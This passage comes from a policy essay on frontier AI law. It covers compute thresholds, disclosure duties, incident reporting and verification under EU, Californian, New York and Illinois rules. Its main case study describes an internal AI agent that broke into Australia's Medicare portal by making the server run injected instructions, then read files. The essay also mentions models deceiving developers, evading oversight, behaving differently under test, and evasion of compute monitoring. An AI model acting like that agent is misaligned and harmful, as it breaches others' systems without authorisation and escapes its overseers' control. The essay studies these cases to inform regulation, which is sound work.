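| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption of systemic risk | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 |
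| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Same | 1 January 2027 |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception.

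Compute is the default test, but the Commission, which applies these rules through its AI Office, can also designate a model below the threshold. Under Annex XIII, it must consider criteria including benchmark results and the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. According to CSIS, the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, begin at 10²³ FLOP.

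The state laws add a revenue test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California uses the same figures.

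The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets thresholds for which developers are bound, at least in its engrossed version, which preceded the governor's signature. Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, gives the same thresholds for the Act. New York originally defined large developers by compute but switched to California's revenue test in an amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The governor signed that version in March 2026.

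A treaty could copy this arrangement, but its drafters would first have to agree on terms. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the "dual-use foundation models" of President Biden's executive order on AI and researchers' "frontier models" don't mean the same thing. The tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and the American states' already means that a company can be in the upper tier in the EU and have no frontier duties in California.

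### Two models and a calculation

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it with the approximation

C = 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

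Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute is almost five times the EU threshold, so the Commission would presume systemic risk. It is less than half the American threshold, so this model would not give its developer frontier duties in California, New York or Illinois. That would be true even if the developer earned $50 billion a year, because revenue only matters for companies that have already passed the compute test.

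Now take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 25 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This model is above every threshold in the table. Suppose its developer earns $300 million a year. In the EU, the duties for systemic risk still apply. In the three states, the company counts as a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish a short report when it releases the model, and it has to report critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, undergo a yearly audit.

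The main penalty clauses in the New York Act and the engrossed Illinois text name only large frontier developers, so a company with $300 million in revenue could apparently fail to report an incident and face no fine under them. Treaty drafters who borrow the two-step test should check that each duty carries a penalty for every developer it binds.

If the company earned $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. For a fast-growing company, this delay could cover an entire generation of models. The revenue test can also miss a well-funded company. Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and still have only the lighter duties.

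The formula is simple, but it requires the right parameter count, N. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, activates 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model far above the EU threshold.

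The formula also omits training after pretraining, whereas the state laws count fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan report 2025 industry estimates that these later stages took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and the later stages made up 15% of the total, the total would be about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator who knew only the parameter and token counts would conclude that the model was exempt.

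Even a company's own engineers could disagree about how much compute went into training a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute should count twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether an experiment that didn't improve the model should count. Two countries that answer these questions differently would have different thresholds even if they used the same number.

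### Hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose the trillion-parameter model above writes 1 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. According to a recital in the EU's AI Act, the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which adds about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The total would still be well below 10²⁵ FLOP, although the small model may have learned much of what made the large one dangerous.

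New York's legislators tried to deal with this in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which, according to CSIS, covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The clause would have missed small, powerful models that developers made in other ways, and it is not in the final text. Designation handles distillation better, as long as the authority learns about the model in time.

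Heavy use of compute after training is harder still to account for. A model like o1 often performs better when it has longer to work on a question, but the extra thinking doesn't change its training compute. If legislators also counted the compute used to run a model, the threshold would mostly measure popularity. The trillion-parameter model would reach 10²⁶ operations after generating about 50 trillion tokens, which a popular service can do in weeks or less. It seems more sensible to leave the entry test alone and require that any safety tests give the model as much thinking time as a paying user could buy.

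Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses another 10²⁴ FLOP to remove its safeguards and improve its hacking. California and New York law define a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. The company is therefore probably outside both laws, though there is some room for argument because the definition of a frontier model also mentions changes to "a preceding foundation model".

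Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law. This exclusion is right for the Dutch firm that adapts a model to write discharge letters, but much harder to justify for the company with the hacking model.

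The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times what the company used. SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold for fine-tuned models, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million in compute, but the company would have been below that too. All of these rules are based on the assumption that a dangerous modification needs a lot of compute, but removing safeguards usually doesn't.

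A company could also split itself so that one firm trains models and earns nothing while a sister firm sells access to them. The state laws address this by adding together the revenue of all companies under common control. DeepSeek's revenue, for instance, would have to include that of High-Flyer, the hedge fund its founder also controls, though American officials would need to obtain the figures. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which should cover two nominally independent firms that train a model together. California's definitions don't include this phrase. Under a treaty, the two firms could be in different countries, so the treaty would have to require their regulators to share information for either to add up the total.

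Finally, a developer may train a model and never release it. California still counts it as a frontier developer, because a company gains that status when it begins training. Release only triggers the report that accompanies a new model. The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and a recital largely excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes. New York covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A treaty about loss of control or theft should follow California, since a model can escape or be stolen before release.

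New York's Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and a public computing consortium, and its definition of a person refers to nongovernmental organisations. These exemptions may be reasonable in state law, but in a treaty they would let a government escape its obligations by moving its most dangerous project into a public laboratory.

### How many models a fixed line would catch

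Counts of models above each threshold are less certain than they look. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. It concludes that the American thresholds would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

That conclusion is too strong. The laws apply to the compute a company actually used, and Epoch can't count a model if nobody outside the company has enough information about it. Anthropic or Google might have passed the threshold without appearing on the list.

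Forecasters expect the number of models above compute thresholds to rise quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated with 90% intervals that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They expected each year to add more models than the year before. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites unnamed analysts who project about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

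Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030. The largest runs would then be 2,000 times larger than a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether that is a problem depends on the threshold's purpose. If models above 10²⁶ are dangerous in themselves, the existence of larger ones doesn't make them safer, and a regulator should want reports on all 200 of them. If the aim is to watch the few companies whose systems nobody yet understands, most of those reports would be a distraction.

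Some legislators have added a cost test to limit the growth. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in compute costs. If the price of compute halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so a joint test narrows as compute gets cheaper, without amendment. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly used the same two figures but required a model to meet only one of them. Cheaper compute would not narrow that test, because every model above 10²⁶ FLOP would remain covered.

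### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a more basic change. They would apply a frontier law to companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or compute, and treat the properties of particular models as secondary. This is partly for a practical reason, which is that a spending test doesn't need a new definition each time developers find another way to improve models. It would have covered OpenAI whether its next product was a huge model or o1-mini. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, in part because their risky products change so quickly.

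They also argue that many risks belong to the company as a whole rather than to any single model. For example, a developer has to protect its research secrets and detect employees who might sabotage safety systems. In their view, the main purpose of regulation at this stage is to help governments understand what the leading companies are doing. They count five to ten such companies in the United States, few enough for a regulator to know each one well.

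A small team with a much better algorithm might build a dangerous model on a budget far below the threshold, and a spending test would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about this kind of efficiency gain when they criticise compute thresholds, but a spending test handles it only when the discovery happens inside a company that is already large. They might reply that new methods usually come from, or soon reach, the biggest spenders. That has often been true, but a treaty meant to last twenty years shouldn't depend on it.

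Reported spending also depends on accounting choices. A company could book research as product development or pay for compute through a partner. A broad definition of AI research might catch a retailer that spends heavily on product recommendations but has never trained a frontier model. A billion dollars pays for more engineers in Hangzhou than in San Francisco, and a government laboratory may have no published budget. Chips are harder to hide than invoices, which is an advantage of using compute as the test in a treaty whose parties don't trust each other.

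Michigan's H.B. 4668, which CSIS describes as far from final approval, combines the two approaches. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on developing models over the previous twelve months. The bill would therefore cover a relatively cheap model from a developer that spends heavily, but not a university's single $6 million project.

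An international version might require disclosure from any company that exceeds either a compute threshold or a high threshold for AI research spending. Making either threshold sufficient would add little burden for the leading developers, since they would exceed both anyway, and would make it harder for companies to avoid disclosure by changing their training methods.

### Staying just below the line

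A threshold changes behaviour when crossing it is expensive. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. They found that far more firms reported 49 employees than 50, and estimated that the regulations had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP in their main model, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

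Some of those firms may have been larger than they reported. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared different official records in 2022 and found that much of the cluster at 49 seemed to come from underreporting. Both kinds of avoidance matter for AI, because a developer could actually stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or train for longer and choose a counting method that gives a lower total.

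Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep training runs just below the compute threshold, and they warn that regulators would respond by auditing training practices, which would make nobody safer. Companies could lose little by stopping a run early. Reducing it from 1.05 × 10²⁶ to 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP saves about 6% of the compute, and because performance improves slowly with scale, users might not notice. By contrast, a firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid regulation gives up growth every year.

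A developer's incentive to stay below a compute threshold depends on the duties that apply above it. Few companies would hold back a flagship model to avoid publishing a safety document that they already publish. A six-month licensing process, or a regulator with power to halt training, would give them a stronger reason to do so. A treaty with heavy duties at 10²⁶ FLOP could reduce this incentive by requiring simple notification from 10²⁵. A company that stopped just short of the upper threshold would still have to tell its regulator how much compute it used, so regulators could see whether models were clustering at 9.9 × 10²⁵.

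### Changing the threshold without a new treaty

Any threshold that negotiators choose will become outdated, so they need a way to revise it without asking every parliament to ratify again. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. That is too frequent for diplomats, and the rules could change in the middle of a developer's training run. A technical body could make revisions that often if the treaty fixed each run's status on the day the run began.

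The Montreal Protocol, an older treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses a tested method that separates adjustments from amendments. A two-thirds vote of the parties, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries, can tighten the schedule for a chemical the Protocol already controls. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

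An AI treaty could similarly let parties lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP by vote, but require ratification to replace compute with research spending as the measure.

The main convention on safety at sea uses tacit acceptance, which treats silence as agreement. Changes to most of its technical rules take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A slow parliament therefore doesn't block everyone else, but a state that objects in time isn't bound by the change. For AI, some governments would probably want to weight objections by computing capacity. The United States might then be able to stop any change alone, because it has so much of the world's AI hardware.

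Negotiators could also adopt a threshold that adjusts automatically. Kumar and Manning tested one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date and found that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable without a vote to change the threshold. But a developer might not know whether it was bound until it learned the size of its competitors' training runs, and the largest run might be secret. The duties attached to a model would also lapse just because someone had trained a larger one. A moving threshold would work better as a trigger for extra scrutiny, with a lower, fixed threshold for basic disclosure.

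National law still has to apply the new threshold to companies, whichever method the parties choose. The EU is well placed for this because the AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois likewise provide for yearly reports that may suggest updates.

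The United States would need to plan ahead, because in 2006 a federal appeals court held that certain later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress had already addressed much of the problem in the Clean Air Act, which orders the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out rules when the parties speed up the Protocol's schedule. Congress could give a regulator the same instruction for an AI threshold, though it would be agreeing to numbers it had not yet seen.

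## What mandatory disclosure would require of frontier developers

Once a developer is above a treaty's threshold, its government has to tell it what to disclose, to whom and by when. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have each set these rules in law, so treaty drafters have examples to copy, though they still have some gaps to fill.

### What a developer would disclose

The most familiar item is a safety framework, in which a developer explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the use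 of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

California leaves the substance to the developer, which must explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous but sets the threshold itself. New York's RAISE Act is slightly more demanding because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one.

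California and New York require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model, with basic facts such as the intended uses. In the report, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

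Developers also have to report incidents after they happen. The two states use the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

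A developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, and the public has no report to read during that time. California and New York therefore require large developers to send the state regulator summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the regulator in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

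Neither state asks developers how much of their research AI systems carry out. A government would want to know because a company whose models do most of its research may improve them faster than regulators expect. A treaty could require developers to report the share of research code that models write, the computing power spent on experiments that models design, and how often staff review the results. Companies' figures would be hard to compare, though, because a model that writes 90% of the code may be following detailed instructions, while one that writes 30% may be deciding which experiments to run.

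### Who should receive it

Publishing everything would let outside researchers look for mistakes, but some of the information is dangerous to publish. A test report that explains which laboratory steps a model helped a novice complete could also help a terrorist. A list of weaknesses in a developer's security would help thieves, and details of its training methods would help competitors. A regulator can read all of this if its staff keep it confidential. American companies would be much less willing to send it to an international body with Chinese officials on its staff, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about American officials.

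A treaty could divide the information roughly like this:

| Information | Recipients | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions; home regulator in full | Yearly, and after material changes |
| Test results | Public in summary; home regulator and approved evaluators in detail | Before release or extensive internal use |
| Incidents | Home regulator and affected states; an international body in outline | Within hours or days of discovery |
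| Internal use | Home regulator | Every three months |
| Automation of research | Home regulator; an international body in comparable totals | Every three months, and after a sudden rise |

The outline sent to an international body might give only the date, the type of incident and whether other companies' models could have the same fault. That would be enough for the body to warn other governments.

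California and New York let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The redaction clauses don't require it to send that version to the regulator, so officials who suspect that a company has hidden something embarrassing may have to go to court to get it. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring developers to file the unredacted text with their home regulator from the start.

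California and New York both keep incident reports and summaries about internal use confidential and exempt them from public-records laws. California's regulator may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. The New York State Senate's text lets that state's regulator share reports with "other governmental entities", which a lawyer could argue includes foreign ones. If the United States joined a treaty that relied on countries sharing this information, Congress would probably need to create a clear legal way to do so.

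A California developer can publish its report of test results when it releases the model, so outsiders may have no chance to read the report before the public starts using the model. To give governments time to react, a treaty would have to require developers to file the report some weeks before release.

### Deadlines, penalties and the EU's Code

The four sets of rules differ most on incidents and outside checks.

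| Rules | Who receives incident reports | Normal deadline | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Optional, but a large developer must disclose how far it used them |
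| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) | Yearly independent audit |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's Code has more reporting deadlines. According to CSIS, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

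When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. New York's 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and a company could try to argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating.

Published accounts give different deadlines for Illinois. CSIS gives 15 days, while Airia, a software vendor, gives 72 hours. Both described the bill before Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, a date that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms.

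The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties are broad, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail, including deadlines. A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it must still report serious incidents if its models meet the Act's test for systemic risk, and it must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

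*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the Code's commitments on incidents as "binding obligations", which is potentially confusing. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, whereas a signatory that ignores the Code loses a convenient way to show that it has complied with the Act. A voluntary code for deployers such as hospitals would not be backed by a similar legal duty.

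Maximum fines are far lower in California and New York than in the EU. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, which would still have been 0.05% of that company's revenue. A large developer is more likely to worry about the lawsuit and the publicity than about the fine.

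New York also requires large developers to file a statement at least every two years. The statement must name three contacts and, if the company is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The developers share the cost of the office that supervises them. Illinois also requires disclosure statements, according to Latham & Watkins.

### What companies have published

Developers published safety information before any of these laws required it, but not reliably. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a description of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. A frontier developer that published its report this late would violate SB 53.

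CSIS cites two broader assessments of the industry's voluntary efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 AI Safety Index* found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded companies on the safety commitments they made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic did best with a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. More encouragingly, researchers at Oxford found that several published frameworks largely matched the safety measures in the EU's Code. But these frameworks describe what companies plan to do, and a company with a complete framework can still test its models badly.

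Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for not following its own published framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI disagreed with that reading of its framework. If the attorney general took up such a case, the outcome would depend on the framework's wording, which OpenAI wrote itself. This gives developers an incentive to write vaguer frameworks to avoid such disputes.

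Companies' confidential filings are much harder to judge. California's first yearly summary of incident reports, with the companies' names removed, is due from 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. Until the summaries appear, most of what the public learns about incidents will come from victims and from companies that choose to announce them.

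### The Medicare breach

One victim, the Australian government, released an unusually detailed record in November 2026, when it tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on these messages, which concern an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending.

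The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. The agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

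By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, told the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

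OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took more than a week to tell its own leaders. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notification. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also promised that investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

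If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date that the documents allow, the existing deadlines would have produced these results:

| Rules | Report due | Recipient | Did the duty apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services | In force, but the breach was probably not a critical safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 15 August | Department of Financial Services | Not in force until 2027, and the same definition |
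| Illinois SB 315 | 15 or 27 August | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Not in force until 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 17 August, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Doubtful, for an internal agent and a victim outside the EU |

California's definition is the main obstacle. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception of the developer. The agent got past Medicare's restrictions, but the published account doesn't suggest that it deceived OpenAI. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators had narrowed some types of incident to those that actually result in harm. The earlier wording might have covered an agent that broke into a government server without hurting anyone.

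Even if California had required a report, OpenAI would have sent it to a state office with no duty to inform the Australian government. None of the deadlines in the table would have required OpenAI to contact that government directly.

A treaty could require a developer to notify the affected state whenever its model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, even if no one is harmed. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after Chernobyl, is a precedent. It requires each party to immediately notify any state that an accident may physically affect, and to name a contact point that is available at all times. An AI developer could notify its home regulator and the affected state's contact point at the same time, since its security team usually knows more than the regulator does.

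With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and the message would have reached an officer on duty instead of a public inbox. To shorten the 54 days before that, the treaty would also have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do online and review them promptly, which is a large task for a company with billions of runs.

Drafters would have to define access so that governments don't receive a notice every time an agent tries a password and fails. They would also have to address developers' fear of prosecution. Breaking into a government server is a crime in most countries, so a developer's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. States could agree not to use the notification itself as evidence, although some would probably object to giving a foreign company that protection.

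### Checking whether a disclosure is true

Services Australia could test OpenAI's account on its own server. Most disclosures have no recipient who can do that, so someone else has to check them.

Auditors can examine a developer's records and interview its staff. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a move from developers' own reports to independent verification. According to an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly, the July 2025 version of SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

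A good auditor could find that a company had skipped a test or left an incident out of its reports. But a company with an undemanding framework will pass an audit that compares its conduct with that framework. Auditors also depend on what the company has recorded. If an auditor had asked OpenAI for its list of known incidents in early July 2026, the Medicare breach would probably not have been on it.

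Evaluators with access to a model can run their own tests instead of reading about the developer's tests. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, says companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. The second exception could become common if few experts exist.

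Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous skill but can't prove that it lacks one. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Evaluators only learn about the version they receive. Australia would have learned little from tests of OpenAI's public models in June about an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards. Developers can also influence evaluators, for example by paying them or controlling their access.

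Whistleblowers may know that a published claim is false. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

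SB 53's whistleblower protection is fairly narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors before the law passed. CSIS notes that New York dropped its whistleblower provisions altogether. But Illinois strengthened the duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An OpenAI employee who had told the Australian government about the breach in August would not have been protected by SB 53, because foreign authorities aren't among its permitted recipients, though a treaty could add them. Whistleblowers still can't report what nobody in the company has noticed, and a small team that trusts its managers may never produce a whistleblower.

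Compute records can help a regulator check whether a developer has crossed the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. He rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close each is to practical use. Cloud providers' billing records are ready now, because they already show which chips a customer uses and for how long. But each provider sees only its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centre has no such provider.

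Software can also recognise AI training from patterns such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested them on developers who try to disguise their work. Electricity meters are cruder, since a climate simulation could draw as much power as training the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training with electricity meters.

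A counter on the chip would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but these counters are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them. Secure versions would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that they don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect attempts to tamper with them.

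Even perfect compute records would not show how well a developer tests a model or what its agents do. An agent that breaks into a website uses almost no computing power compared with training. The records are most useful when combined with the other checks, because a company hiding a large training run would then have to deceive its auditors, keep the run out of its cloud provider's reports and rely on every engineer involved to stay silent.

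### Does disclosure reduce risk?

Critics can object that a truthful report doesn't make a model safer. A developer could publish a frank account of a dangerous model and release the model the same day. It could also weaken its framework whenever that was convenient, since California requires only that it publish the change and give a reason. Governments might then believe they had dealt with the problem because they had received the reports.

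Evidence from other fields gives limited support for mandatory disclosure. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and traced the apparent effect to a salmonella outbreak before the grades began. Even if the grades did work, they relied on diners being able to avoid restaurants with a C, whereas Services Australia could not choose which companies' agents visited its website.

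Supporters of disclosure can reply that the recipient doesn't have to be a customer, because governments also need to hear about incidents to repair their systems and justify stricter rules. Services Australia began fixing its portal within days of reading OpenAI's email. If the email had arrived in August, anyone else who found the same flaw would have had less time to use it. The breach also led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation that Australia's government wants to introduce in 2027.

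This reply is convincing for incidents, because the people who receive the report can usually do something about it, but it is weaker for test results. If a California official reads that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the release, and the attorney general can sue only if the developer has broken a disclosure rule or its own framework. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

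## Voluntary codes for deployers and how well such codes work

Whether governments should rely on voluntary codes for hospitals, banks and most software firms depends partly on how much risk these deployers create and partly on whether such codes change what organisations do.

### What a hospital would do under a code

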